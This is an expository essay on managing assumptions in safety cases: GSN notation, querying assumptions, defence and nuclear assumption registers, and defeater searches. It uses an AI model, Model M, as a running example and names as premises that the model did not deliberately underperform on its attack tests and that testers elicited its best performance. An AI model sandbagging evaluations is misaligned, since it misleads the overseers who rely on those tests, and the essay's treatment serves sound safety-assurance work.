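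Two reviewers who share a large case could easily read the same element differently. In Graydon's illustration, reviewer A examines the place where the drafter attached a hazard list and thinks the list only explains a term, so there is nothing to check. Reviewer B examines the argument lower down and takes the attachment as a claim that the list is complete, which B assumes somebody has already checked. The argument depends on the list being complete, but neither reviewer checks this even though both know about the element, so the system may go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

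Graydon's remedy is to use context elements only to explain terms. Each would have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its explanation, and readers would judge the argument as if Y replaced X throughout. Drafters could not explain a term in two ways in the same place or use a term to explain itself. They should mark explained terms visibly and avoid terms whose ordinary meaning might mislead.

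In the reworked insulin pump argument, one context element reads "Identified credible hazards: the hazards listed in the hazard log". A new goal reads "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", and it needs support like any other goal.

Substitution would also expose a description that makes Model M's tests sound more realistic than the safety case has shown. Suppose a drafter writes the goal "Model M fails at realistic attacks" and attaches the context "Realistic attacks: the challenges in test suite T". After the substitution, the goal reads "Model M fails at the challenges in test suite T". To conclude that Model M fails at real attacks, the drafter has to add the premise that the tests resemble them, and can no longer put that premise in a context element.

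Graydon accepts that the rule would make some arguments wordier, and argues for it from a close reading of texts and from hypothetical reviewers. The paper includes no experiment on how often real reviewers disagree about context, and very few published safety arguments were available to test whether drafters need context for anything else. These gaps don't affect the finding that the definitions conflict, which anyone can check by comparing them.

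### How far version 3 answers the critique

Version 3 does not adopt the proposal, and a context element may still be either a reference or a statement. SCSC now describes a contextual statement as one that "makes an assertion in the argument structure", but also tells drafters not to use context for information intended to support a claim's validity. These positions are compatible when the statement only limits the claim's scope. For example, "The contractors for this project are 'BTR Construction'" could be false, but it is not a reason to believe that the contractors did good work. A list of hazards is harder to fit with both positions, because the conclusion depends on the list being complete. Version 3 reprints the insulin pump argument with the list still entered as context, and there is still no goal claiming that it is complete.

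Drafters can address the problem with a new symbol, the assurance claim point, which is a small black square placed on a link or on an element that refers to a document. Its identifier leads to a separate argument for confidence at that point. For a context element, SCSC uses one square on the link for arguing that the document is appropriate to the claim, and another on the element for arguing that the document is trustworthy. Together, these arguments address largely the same claims as the silent assertions that Graydon identified.

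In the standard's insulin pump example, the design documentation might be untrustworthy because the word processor corrupted it or somebody used the wrong version. It might be inappropriate because a patient has altered the pump so that it no longer matches its design. The confidence argument responds to this second doubt by claiming that patients are generally responsible and there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect any tampering.

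A drafter who uses claim points conscientiously therefore answers much of Graydon's complaint, but claim points are optional. They also move premises out of the main diagram. In the example, the premise that patients are generally responsible sits in a side argument that a reader can reach only by following the square.

The second extension, which SCSC calls dialectic, lets reviewers record their doubts in the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from a challenging goal or solution to any element or link, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Suppose an outside team writes better software and gets Model M to pass T. A reviewer can add the team's report as a solution, draw a dashed arrow from it to A2, and put a cross over A2. SCSC's summary of the changes relates this extension to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases, which followed the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. If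 nobody wrote a premise down, there is no symbol for the arrow to point to, but a reviewer can still challenge the step that relies on it.

Deciding how far a defeat spreads takes expert judgement. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal that loses one of its three supporting goals still holds, but with weaker support. In the Model M case, G1 has no other support, so a cross over A2 leaves it without an argument. SCSC suggests recording the reasons for such judgements in the text accompanying the diagram.

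### Generating a register by query

Software can extract a safety case's assumptions if the case exists as data and not only as a picture. Different tools need a common format for this, and the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, publishes one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to convert GSN elements to this format. An assumption becomes a claim labeled "assumed", and a justification becomes a claim labeled "axiomatic". A strategy becomes a piece of reasoning attached to a link rather than a claim. A context element becomes an axiomatic claim if it makes a statement, and a reference if it points to a document.

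The label a premise receives in the data therefore depends on the symbol the drafter chooses. "System has no common mode failures" is "assumed" if the drafter enters it as an assumption and "axiomatic" if the drafter enters it as context, although it is equally doubtful either way. However, the conversion code that SCSC publishes with the explanation does not set the "axiomatic" label in its rule for context statements. Before conversion, every claim in a GSN model has the label "asserted" under SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), so a search for assumptions at that stage has to use the type of element instead.

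Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, made such searches practical. They translated the binding parts of version 3 into an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary of things and relations with rules for reasoning about them. Users can put questions to a safety case in SPARQL, a standard query language. The team set itself 15 questions that engineers, domain experts and auditors might ask, such as which goals lack evidence. None of them asks for a list of assumptions, but in the ontology's vocabulary the query is short:

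```
SELECT ?id ?statement ?element
WHERE {
  ?assumption a gsn:Assumption ;
              schema:identifier ?id ;
              gsn:statement ?statement .
  ?element gsn:inContextOf ?assumption .
}
```

This query finds every assumption and returns its identifier, its text and the goal or strategy it is attached to. For the Model M fragment, it would return four rows, A1 to A4. Core GSN has no fields for an owner or a status, so somebody would have to add those to make the list a full register. Anyone can rerun the query after each change to the case to keep the register consistent with the diagram.

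When a user marks an assumption as invalid in OntoGSN, a rule also marks the elements it is attached to as invalid. This is reasonable, since the argument for those elements has lost a premise. A parallel rule makes a claim untrue whenever its assumption is untrue. This goes too far, because if A2 is untrue, G1 is unsupported but may still be true.

The more serious weakness is in what the query looks for. It selects elements by type, and the drafter chose the type. In the plain-text version of GSN described in *Syntax in YAML*, for example, an element is an assumption because the drafter's prefix or label makes it one. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues state that their ontology does not check whether the statements inside the elements make sense, so it can't notice a premise in the wrong place. A different drafter could have recorded all four of Model M's premises without using a single assumption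 element:

| Premise | Element used | Wording | Form in SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble real attacks | Context (statement) | "T is a suite of realistic attack challenges" | Axiomatic claim |
| The testers got the model's best performance | Justification | "The testers used the best prompts and tools available" | Axiomatic claim |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Strategy | "Argument by appeal to the model's genuine failure on T" | Reasoning |
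| Users will have no better tools than the testers had | Context (reference) | "Conditions of deployment (Ref Z)" | Reference to a document |

The query would return nothing for this version. A drafter might write it this way deliberately, but a careful drafter could also do so by imitating published examples.

The control-system example has only one assumption element, which is about hazards. It also has a justification, "SIL apportionment is correct and complete". A SIL, or safety integrity level, is a grade for how dependable a safety function has to be, and the argument relies on the developers having graded the primary and secondary protection systems correctly. The query would miss this claim, even though it could be wrong and SCSC remarks that a reader might reasonably question it. The insulin pump argument and the standard's partly developed example of an industrial press have no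 assumption elements. The press argument addresses "all identified operating hazards", but no element records the assumption that these are all the hazards.

Premises are hardest to recover when they appear only in the wording of a strategy. SCSC warns against "load-bearing" strategies because the goals below a strategy don't support a claim made inside it, and the claim remains unacknowledged. In the table, the premise about sandbagging appears only in the word "genuine", so a query by element type will not find it.

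One fix is to make the query also return every context element, justification and strategy. For the control system this would produce ten entries, which a reviewer could read in minutes. For a case with thousands of elements it would produce a long list, mostly of definitions and document titles, and a person would still have to decide which entries could be false and would matter if they were. An entry such as "Operating Role and Context" gives only the name of a document, so a reviewer would have to read that document to find any premise about how people will operate the system.

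## Assumption registers in defence and nuclear safety

Goal Structuring Notation has no field for an assumption's owner or status, so somebody still has to manage the list of assumptions that a query returns. In British defence and nuclear work, some rules and guidance oblige the writer of a safety case to record assumptions, and some ask the writer to collect them in one place. Recording alone can leave a premise buried, because a contractor can document an assumption thoroughly in a file that no reviewer opens.

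### The Master Data and Assumptions List

The UK Ministry of Defence calls its assumption register the Master Data and Assumptions List and gives advice on it in two short paragraphs of ASEMS procedure SMP12. The Ministry warns that the strength of a safety claim depends on how realistic and credible its assumptions are. Where trial results or other evidence cannot replace an assumption, it wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree the assumption before the Safety Case Report comes up for review. It suggests doing this with a standalone list, which a project can issue, review and update long before the report exists.

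Other parts of the procedure suggest why the timing matters. Safety Case Reports support decisions such as starting user trials or committing to production. By the time a report reaches its reviewers, the contractor has built calculations on every assumption in it, and the project has a date to meet. The Ministry warns that if a project allows too little time for review, either problems will go undetected or the authorities will refuse to sign and the milestone will slip.

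Suppose the safety case for an army vehicle assumes that every driver has had two weeks of training, but the training school can offer only three days. If the school learns of the assumption from the finished report, the contractor must redo the analysis of driver error or redesign the controls, or the Ministry must arrange the extra training. If the school had raised the problem a year earlier, resolving it would have taken a few meetings.

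The people who agree an assumption may not be the people who accept the risk. The Ministry uses "agree" to mean confirming that a document fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows, and "authorise" to mean accepting responsibility. The head of the training school can therefore vouch for the two weeks without taking a view on the brakes, and the official who authorises the report can rely on a specialist's opinion. However, the Ministry asks for specialists with knowledge but does not require them to be independent, so they may work for the contractor whose case depends on the answer.

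A list of assumptions also helps with staff turnover, which the Ministry gives as a reason for keeping written safety cases. The official with delegated responsibility for safety remains the custodian of the whole case, but the person in that post will change, and the contractor may too. Someone who takes over ten years into a vehicle's life cannot ask the original engineers what they assumed.

The Ministry offers the list only as an example of a suitable mechanism and leaves its layout to the project. Neither paragraph calls for an owner, a status or a ranking. The list holds data as well as assumptions, so a load-bearing assumption might appear between routine figures for weight and temperature.

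The template for the Safety Case Report gives examples of what to put under its "Assumptions" heading: numbers of personnel, training levels, operational profiles, time in service and the operating environment. These all concern how people will use the system, not how the analysts did their work. A drafter who followed the examples for Model M would record the premise about users' tools, but could easily leave out the premises that the testers got the model's best performance and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

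### What defence contractors must record

ASEMS guides the Ministry of Defence's projects. Defence Standard 00-056 sets contractors' obligations when a contract invokes it. Part 1 of Issue 8, the Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), replaced every "should" in the requirements with "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. The Ministry can still tailor the standard to a project by removing clauses that do not apply.

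The contractor keeps most of its safety records in what the standard calls the information set, from which the safety case draws its evidence. The contractor must record assumptions at successive steps of the analysis. When it works out how the equipment might fail, it must record all the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind that assessment. When it estimates how likely and how severe the resulting accidents are, and again when it compares the risks with the agreed criteria, it must record the assumptions so that they can be "reviewed and reconstructed".

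Reconstruction is a demanding test, because a reviewer has to be able to redo the calculation from the record. Suppose the contractor estimates that the army vehicle's brakes will fail dangerously once in every 100,000 hours of driving. It assumes that each of the 200 vehicles runs for 500 hours a year, so the fleet will run for 100,000 hours a year and have about one dangerous failure. If the army now plans 1,000 hours a year for each vehicle, a reviewer can see that the yearly number of failures should double, but only if the record includes the 500-hour assumption as well as the result.

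The test works less well for assumptions that never entered the calculation. The contractor may have taken the failure rate from vehicles driven on dry roads. A reviewer could reproduce the figure of one failure a year without noticing that the army intends to drive through salt water. Asking for the source of each number would help only if the source describes the conditions in which the number was measured.

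The contractor must also report assumptions to the people who rely on them. Safety case reports must include information on assumptions and limitations "regarding the safe use" of the system. So must a separate summary of the information set, which the contractor writes for whoever will operate the system or connect it to other systems. If the contract requires command summaries, these set out the assumptions and limitations for a commander who must manage the risk to life, and may cover a single mission or sortie.

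The contractor must record everything that underpins its risk evaluation, but its duty to report arguably covers only the assumptions that concern safe use. The official who signs the report might therefore never see an assumption about the quality of the contractor's own testing, even though it would be in the information set, as the standard requires.

Once the vehicle is in service, a contractor that supports it must review the safety case against service data and look for places where operations differ from predictions or assumptions. For example, the Ministry of Defence says, the risk to life may be much higher than estimated, or people may operate the system outside its declared limits. The contractor then has to agree any remedial action with the Ministry and carry out its share. But much of the data may come from the armed forces, and the standard cannot place duties on the Ministry.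 A contractor that did not negotiate access to mileage or running-hours data in its contract may be unable to check the assumption of 500 hours.

### Assumptions between systems

The standard is most specific about assumptions where one contractor's equipment meets another's. Each contractor must record what it assumes about neighbouring systems, including planned ones, and what other organisations are entitled to assume about its own. The Ministry's examples include the maximum strength of an electromagnetic field, connector materials and the delay in data that one system passes to another.

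Suppose a missile's maker assumes that the radio field around the launcher never exceeds 200 volts per metre, and the maker of the ship's radar states that others may rely on a maximum of 150. The radar maker's statement gives the missile maker's assumption some support. If an upgraded radar later produces 250 volts per metre at the launcher, the two records conflict, even though neither company made a mistake in its own analysis. The standard requires contractors to resolve such conflicts, and to involve the Ministry when the solution is beyond one contractor's control.

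The Ministry concedes that the scheme "will not be infallible", because contractors can anticipate only some of the ways people will combine their products. It also works only for assumptions that both sides write down. Still, it gives a reviewer something to compare an assumption with, which few other register entries have. Model M's developer could use the same scheme with a company that builds the model into its own product. The developer would record that it assumes the model will not be trained further, and the company would record what it intends to do to the model.

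### Recording assumptions and keeping one list

Each of these clauses creates a duty to record or report, but none requires the contractor to list every assumption in one place, or to track assumptions as closely as hazards and safety requirements. The standard does require a single record of hazards, the hazard log, and the contractor must keep the status of every hazard visible throughout the contract. Contractors must also be able to trace each safety requirement back to its source and forward to the evidence that they have met it.

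A contractor could therefore leave several hundred assumptions in the calculations they belong to and still comply with the relevant clauses. An independent auditor is entitled to reasonable access to the information set, so one who already doubts the running hours and knows which calculation to open could find that assumption. An auditor with no particular doubt yet would have to read everything, and would probably sample instead.

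Scattered records can also get lost when work moves between companies. The Ministry notes that a contractor might not have to deliver the safety case at all. If the Ministry wants to move equipment support to another company, the contract must explicitly provide for handing over the case. Otherwise, the new contractor may receive only the assumptions in the reports, while the previous contractor keeps the rest.

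The advice in ASEMS would complement the duties in the standard. The standard requires contractors only to record assumptions, and ASEMS proposes a Master Data and Assumptions List, though only as guidance. A project that wants an enforceable register can name this list in the contract and specify what each entry must contain.

### What British nuclear inspectors look for

Nuclear operators, by contrast, must have an adequate safety case under their site licence, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not prescribe its format. ONR's guide for inspectors, NS-TAST-GD-051, describes what a good case usually contains. An operator that leaves out an assumption breaks no specific rule on registers, but the omission may help persuade an inspector that the case is inadequate.

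The guide says that the writer should make clear any assumptions behind an argument, identify the key ones, explain the basis for them and show how sensitive the results are to them. If a facility depends on another facility, or on an outside service such as the electricity grid, the operator should also substantiate what it assumes about the facility or service. An operator that divides a site into several safety cases should be able to show that their assumptions are consistent.

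Nuclear plants also have successive safety cases for design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. ONR expects each one to identify the constraints it places on later stages, "including key assumptions to carry forward". For example, a designer might calculate the life of a pipe on the assumption that the operator will inspect a certain weld every ten years. The builders then have to leave room for the inspection equipment, and the operator has to schedule the inspection. If the assumption is recorded only in the designer's stress calculation, the builders may not know about it and may block access to the weld.

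The guide also quotes the explanation of principle SC.5 from the 2014 edition of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases. According to this explanation, writers should identify potential weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary or main conclusions. They should also identify measures that could mitigate the weaknesses and explain how they are dealing with any outstanding safety issues.

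A doubtful load-bearing assumption is a potential weakness, so on this advice it belongs near the front. That would make it easier to find premises that are written down but buried. ONR's inspectors have seen the opposite practice in probabilistic analyses that look impressive but rest on insufficient or unreliable data. When the summary does not make this clear, decision makers do not get a balanced view of the risks. The advice is fairly loose, because it gives the summary only as an example of a suitable place.

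The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists other common problems relevant to managing assumptions. Some safety cases contain assumptions that do not match the actual plant. The builders may have departed from the design, later modifications may have changed the plant, or the authors may not have known it well. Some cases do not fully identify their claims about outside services, or cite no evidence for them. In others, the authors defer a problem they should have solved to a "forward action plan" with uncertain timescales.

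An assumption register could easily become that sort of plan. An entry marked "to be confirmed" may stay unconfirmed while the plant operates if it has no date or owner, even though it looks responsible. The list of problems summarises inspectors' experience and gives no frequencies, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether operators with registers do better.

### The 2026 revision of the nuclear principles

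ONR is replacing the 2014 principles. The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps a principle numbered SC.5, but it now lists nine qualities that a safety case should have. One is balance, meaning that the case "recognises strengths, weaknesses, optimism, conservatism and uncertainty". A separate principle, SC.7, covers uncertainty. The draft's eight principles on safety cases no longer include the advice on showing weaknesses in the summary.

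| Matter | 2014 edition, as quoted in the guide | 2026 draft principles on safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | Writers should identify them clearly | A balanced case recognises them |
| Where to show them | For example, in the summary or main conclusions | No place suggested |
| Examples of uncertainty in the basis of the case | Analytical methods and codes, underlying assumptions, data, margins and factors of safety | Definition of hazards, use of analytical methods |
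| Outstanding safety issues | Writers should make clear how they are addressing them | No equivalent sentence |

The change in the third row is small, but it removes assumptions from the examples. An inspector could still object that a hidden assumption makes the case unbalanced. But the operator could reply that it had recognised the weakness in an appendix, and the inspector would have less basis for a response under the draft principles than under the 2014 text.

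This should not be read as a decision that weaknesses no longer matter, because ONR (2026) explains in the consultation document that it has cut the word count substantially and separated its main expectations from detailed supporting guidance. It also stresses that safety cases are primarily for operators, not regulators. The advice on summaries could well remain in the guidance. NS-TAST-GD-051 already contains it twice, once as a quotation from the 2014 principles and once in its own description of a balanced case. The second version will not lapse with the 2014 edition, but ONR will presumably have to revise the guide because it cites the old paragraph numbers throughout.

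Other parts of the draft principles do cover assumptions, and say that operators should consider the original design assumptions when they periodically reappraise their safety measures, including how materials behave and how climate change affects external hazards. During periods of unusually high risk, operators should monitor the plant to make sure the assumptions in the safety case remain valid. They should also disclose any substantial influence that artificial intelligence has had on a safety case's content or analysis. Readers would want to know this because software that drafts an argument may introduce assumptions nobody in the organisation chose.

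ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced the start of an eight-week consultation on 27 July. The questions covered the risk framework and the treatment of hazards in some detail. None was specifically about the safety case principles, although respondents could comment on anything. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September, and the regulator aims to publish the final principles in December 2026. ONR has said it may revise them again after that.

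### Passing assumptions to a future operator

Generic Design Assessment lets a reactor designer ask ONR to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. The designer then has to make assumptions about a plant that another organisation may build and run. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a 470-megawatt power station built largely from factory-made modules, entered the process in April 2022.

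Rolls-Royce SMR's *Environment, Safety, Security and Safeguards Case Version 2, Tier 1, Chapter 1* (2024), the introduction to the company's case, has a section headed "Assumptions and Commitments for the Future Dutyholder / Licensee / Permit Holder". The parties named in the heading, which could all be one company, inherit the entries. The dutyholder is legally responsible for safety, the licensee holds the nuclear site licence, and the permit holder holds the environmental permits.

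The operator inherits both assumptions, which the designer has relied on and the operator has to keep true, and commitments, which are work still to be done, such as writing the emergency procedures. Both can be easy to overlook at the design stage, when the company's chapters on operations and emergency preparedness necessarily contain little detail.

The company designs for a "generic site envelope", a set of characteristics broad enough to cover a range of sites in Great Britain. Every calculation that uses the envelope assumes that the real site will fall inside it, and a buyer inherits that assumption. A buyer who chooses a site with stronger earthquakes or higher floods than the envelope allows will have to justify the design again for those conditions, so the buyer needs to know about the assumption before choosing. Without a list of assumptions, the buyer would have to look for it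 in the case's 33 top-level chapters and the two tiers of documents beneath them.

An inherited entry also needs a version number. Rolls-Royce SMR revises its safety case as the design matures. Version 2 corresponds to Reference Design 7, but its probabilistic safety analysis models Reference Design 6, because engineers use the results for one design to improve the next. This delay is normal, and Rolls-Royce SMR explains it openly. But anyone who applies the results to Reference Design 7 is assuming that nothing important changed between the two designs, and an entry that refers only to "the design" would hide that assumption.

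Where evidence does not exist yet, the company uses a "route map" for each chapter to document the arguments and evidence it is working towards, as far as it knows them. Each chapter's conclusions also comment on the remaining gaps. Both track claims that the designer itself expects to support. Assumptions about the operator are harder to track, because the designer may have finished its work before anyone can tell whether they are true.

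The published regulatory evidence about the company is encouraging but indirect. ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Management for Safety and Quality Assurance* (2024) covered the system the company uses to produce its design and safety case. Inspectors met the company's staff, reviewed samples of its documents and monitored how it controlled its lists of documents and submissions. They concluded that the company was making adequate progress and found no fundamental safety shortfall.

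This is some reason to trust that entries will not disappear between versions of the case. It is weaker evidence that they are the right entries, since a company can control a list perfectly and still leave out an important assumption. The best test would be an operator's attempt to run a plant with the list it inherited. In 2024 the company aimed to deploy its first power station in the early 2030s, so that test is years away.

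### Verifying assumptions and protecting them

American nuclear practice is more explicit about how to handle recorded assumptions. NQA-1, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality assurance standard for nuclear facilities, requires engineers to document the assumptions in a design analysis and indicate which ones must be verified as the design proceeds.

For example, an engineer may have to design the support for a pump before anyone has chosen the pump. The engineer assumes a weight of 900 kilograms and marks the assumption as unverified. If the supplier later delivers a pump that weighs 1,100 kilograms, engineers can use the mark to find the calculation they need to redo. Under NQA-1, they must finish verifying a design before anyone relies on the equipment. An unverified assumption therefore has a deadline, whereas ONR found that some forward action plans had none.

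Verification suits facts that will settle. Other assumptions stay true only if people keep them true, and for these American facilities use operating limits. The US Department of Energy's DOE-STD-3009 explains how to write safety analyses for nuclear facilities other than reactors, such as plutonium laboratories. Analysts commonly estimate how much harmful material an accident would release by multiplying five quantities:

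Release = MAR × DR × ARF × RF × LPF

MAR, the material at risk, is the amount present. DR, the damage ratio, is the fraction of that material that the accident affects. ARF is the fraction of the affected material that becomes airborne, and RF is the fraction of the airborne material fine enough to breathe in. LPF, the leak path factor, is the fraction of that breathable material that escapes from the building.

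Suppose a room contains 1,000 grams of plutonium powder and a fire affects half of it. One part in a thousand becomes airborne, a tenth of that is fine enough to breathe in, and a tenth of the fine powder gets past the doors and filters. With these invented figures,

Release = 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 grams

If staff store 2,000 grams in the room, the release doubles from 0.005 to 0.01 grams. If instead somebody has propped the doors open and all the fine powder escapes, it rises tenfold from 0.005 to 0.05 grams.

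No rule for staff can change the fraction of powder that a fire lifts into the air, so the analyst has to support that assumption with experiments. Staff control the amount of plutonium in the room and the state of the doors, so the facility can turn assumptions about these into Technical Safety Requirements, which are binding limits on how it operates. For example, staff might have to weigh the plutonium already there before bringing in more. British site licences similarly require operators to identify the limits and conditions necessary for safety. Under ONR's draft principles, assumptions about how long workers spend in each area should also be "properly reflected in formal control measures".

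As with the ban on training Model M further, the safety case then depends on people obeying the limit, but somebody can check this every day. When a Ministry of Defence project goes ahead with limits of this kind, ASEMS advises the responsible official to consider how to tell users about them and how to enforce them. The official should also ask whether several limits might interact badly, and whether a limit creates new hazards. For example, a rule that keeps the laboratory's doors shut might slow an evacuation.

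Model M's premises need different treatment. A second team can test the model for longer and with other methods to partly verify that the first team got its best performance. Blocking further training protects only part of the premise about users' tools, because the developer cannot verify or forbid what other people will build next year. For the rest of that premise, the developer can only monitor and set a date after which it will stop relying on the premise.

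### The fields of a working register

The British and American rules together suggest most of the fields that a register needs, though they do not set out a standard form. NQA-1 supports recording whether somebody has verified an assumption, and DOE-STD-3009 supports recording any limit that protects it. Rolls-Royce SMR's reference designs show why each entry needs a version, and the Ministry of Defence's procedure supplies the field for who agreed it. The owner should have the authority to act if the assumption fails, because an owner without it can do little more than update the entry.

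A long register also needs to be ranked. Multiplying how much the safety case depends on an assumption by the chance that the assumption is false gives a rough ranking, and the top entries are candidates for the summary of the safety case. If the register has a field for whether each entry belongs in the summary, the drafter has to decide for each assumption whether the person who signs will see it. The 2014 nuclear principles encouraged that decision, but the draft of their replacement leaves it to the writer.

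The table fills in one entry for Model M, using the figures from the earlier examples. The other details are invented.

| Field | What it is for | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Linking the entry to the diagram | A2 |
| Statement | Fixing what has to be true, and until when | Until the review date, users will have no better tools than the testers had |
| Place in the argument | Tracing what loses support if it is false | Attached to strategy S1, which supports the top claim, G1 |
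| Load | Ranking | Confidence in the top claim falls from 98% to 30% if it is false |
| Chance of being false | Ranking | 10% |
| Basis | Letting a reviewer reconstruct the judgement | The testers compared their tools with public ones during the week of testing. They had no information about private tools |
| Strength of knowledge | Showing how far to trust the 10% | Weak |
| Version | Preventing use with a different system | Model M 1.0, test suite T version 3 |
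| Treatment | Choosing whether to verify, protect or monitor | Monitor. A block on further training gives partial protection |
| Owner | Making one person responsible | Head of deployment, who can withdraw the model |
| Agreed by | Recording an informed opinion | Two outside security specialists, a month before the safety case went to review |
| Related entries | Finding combined effects | A3, the testers got the model's best performance. Both draw on the same ten-point margin |
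| Warning sign | Prompting an early review | Anyone gets Model M above 25% on T. The testers got 20%, and the argument fails at 30% |
| Review date | Ending reliance on an old judgement | Three months after release |
| Status | Showing what remains to be done | Agreed but unverified |
| Inherited by | Telling others what they rely on | Any company that builds Model M into its own product |
| In the summary? | Putting it in front of the person who signs | Yes, on the first page |

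## Finding missing assumptions and checking that recorded ones still hold

Safety engineers have to identify an assumption such as A2 before they can record it in the register, and then notice if it later becomes false. They have procedures for both tasks, but very little data on how well the procedures for finding assumptions work.

### Asking how each step could fail

People who check their own argument tend to look for reasons why it is right. A search for defeaters makes them do the opposite, one step at a time:

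1. Pick a single step, in which some claims or evidence support a conclusion.
2. Suppose that the support is true and the conclusion false, and describe how that could happen.
3. Record each description as a defeater of that step.
4. Investigate each defeater until evidence rules it out or somebody changes the argument or the system to deal with it.
5. If neither is possible, enter the premise that it will not happen in the register as an assumption.

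One step in Model M's argument goes from "M cannot pass T with the tools the testers gave it" to "M cannot pass T in users' hands". A reviewer supposes that the first claim is true and the second false, and asks how this could happen. The users might have better tools, which A2 already covers. The developer might have released a different model by mistake, but can rule this out by comparing a digital fingerprint of the released file with that of the tested one. Or the users might have the same tools as the testers but try more times.

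The register doesn't cover this last possibility. Suppose the testers gave Model M ten attempts at each challenge, and each attempt at one particular challenge has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for the testers' ten attempts and over 99% for a user who makes 500.

The missing premise is that users will make no more attempts at a task than the testers allowed. It should have its own entry, A5, even though A3, the assumption that the testers got the model's best performance, could be read as including it. A team could write perfect prompts and still stop after ten attempts, and few people reading A3 would think to ask how many attempts the team made.

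Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and reviewing safety cases, has rules for handling a doubt once somebody has raised it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) let a reviewer start with a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" and attach it to any part of the argument. Their software then marks the challenged claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. Nobody can treat the case as complete until someone has investigated the doubt. If the doubt is justified, the drafter must change the case, and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. If the doubt is mistaken, it can stay in the case as a comment for later reviewers with the same worry.

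In one worked example, an electrician claims that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The electrician also makes a side claim that there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer who doubts the side claim finds that each part could work today and fail soon afterwards. In the argument, "works" meant only "works now", so the electrician has to add a claim about how long the parts will last.

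The software counts a claim with nothing beneath it as unsupported, but counts the same claim as true once the drafter labels it an assumption and writes a justification. A drafter can therefore close a gap by relabelling the claim, and only a person can judge whether the justification is good enough. A reviewer who thinks it isn't can attach a defeater to the assumption and reopen the case.

Eliminative argumentation applies the search to the whole argument. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed it from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists should establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. The electrician would start from "the light is faulty", list every possible fault and rule each one out. This discourages wishful thinking, but, as with a hazard log, the conclusion holds only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to argue for the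 positive claim and use defeaters to test it. They compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave systematic search methods to a separate document, so a reviewer who follows their rules still has to think of the doubts.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts also draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, usually without a diagram of the argument. American agencies teach them a group exercise called the key assumptions check:

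1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Challenge each premise. Ask why it must be true, whether it would hold in all conditions, and whether it was truer in the past than it is now.
4. Keep the premises on which the judgement depends, and note what information would show that one of them had failed.

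In October 2002, police hunting a sniper around Washington searched for a white van or truck because early witnesses had reported one. The two killers were driving a blue Chevrolet. Anyone who had written down "the sniper drives a white van" and asked why it must be true would have seen how little evidence supported it.

The check starts from the overall conclusion, so a group can use it on a document that nobody has broken into steps. Starting there also makes it easier to miss a premise deep in the argument. A group checking Model M would probably list A1 and A2, because they are about the outside world, but might find A5 only if one member was a professional penetration tester who knew how often attackers retry.

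### How well people find gaps

Some of the few data on human reviewers come from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006). Two members of the team independently read three real safety cases and marked reasoning they thought faulty. They then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies. The column for fallacies that both reviewers found is calculated from the other counts.

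| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, after the reviewers dropped one |
| Air traffic management across European airspace | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The overlap in the first row is even smaller than it looks because all four shared findings were instances of one faulty inference, which appears 15 times in the argument. Reviewer A marked only the first few instances, while reviewer B marked every one. If that inference counts as one problem, the safety case had 15 different problems and the reviewers agreed on only one of them.

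Some of the fallacies involved missing premises. Both reviewers noticed that the arguments about European airspace did not consider what happens when an aircraft passes from one region's controllers to the next. They depended on the unstated premise that regions that are safe separately are also safe together. In the waste case, the drafters stated their assumption that anyone who might disturb the store would have present-day technology or moderate improvements on it. This resembles Model M's assumption about users' tools, except that the store has to remain safe for at least ten million years. Greenwell and colleagues thought the assumption was hard to avoid, but pointed out that an unforeseen invention could make the analysis irrelevant.

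The overlap between two independent reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed, using the calculation ecologists use to count fish. In the third safety case, reviewer B found four of reviewer A's ten fallacies, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the fallacies, B's eight imply a total of about 20, six more than the 14 the reviewers found between them. This is probably an underestimate, because the calculation treats every fallacy as equally easy to spot, and buried premises are harder to spot than most. Still, Model M's developer could have two teams list the argument's assumptions separately, and a small overlap would be a reason to keep looking.

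Greenwell's team did not set out to measure consistency. They had only two reviewers, neither an expert in the systems concerned, and nobody knew how many fallacies the documents contained. Their main product was a checklist of 33 fallacies in eight groups. One fallacy, "oversimplification", is citing results from a model of a system without showing that the model matches the system. A reviewer who looked for it in Model M's argument would find A1, the premise that the tests resemble real attacks. The team did not test whether reviewers find more fallacies with the checklist than without it.

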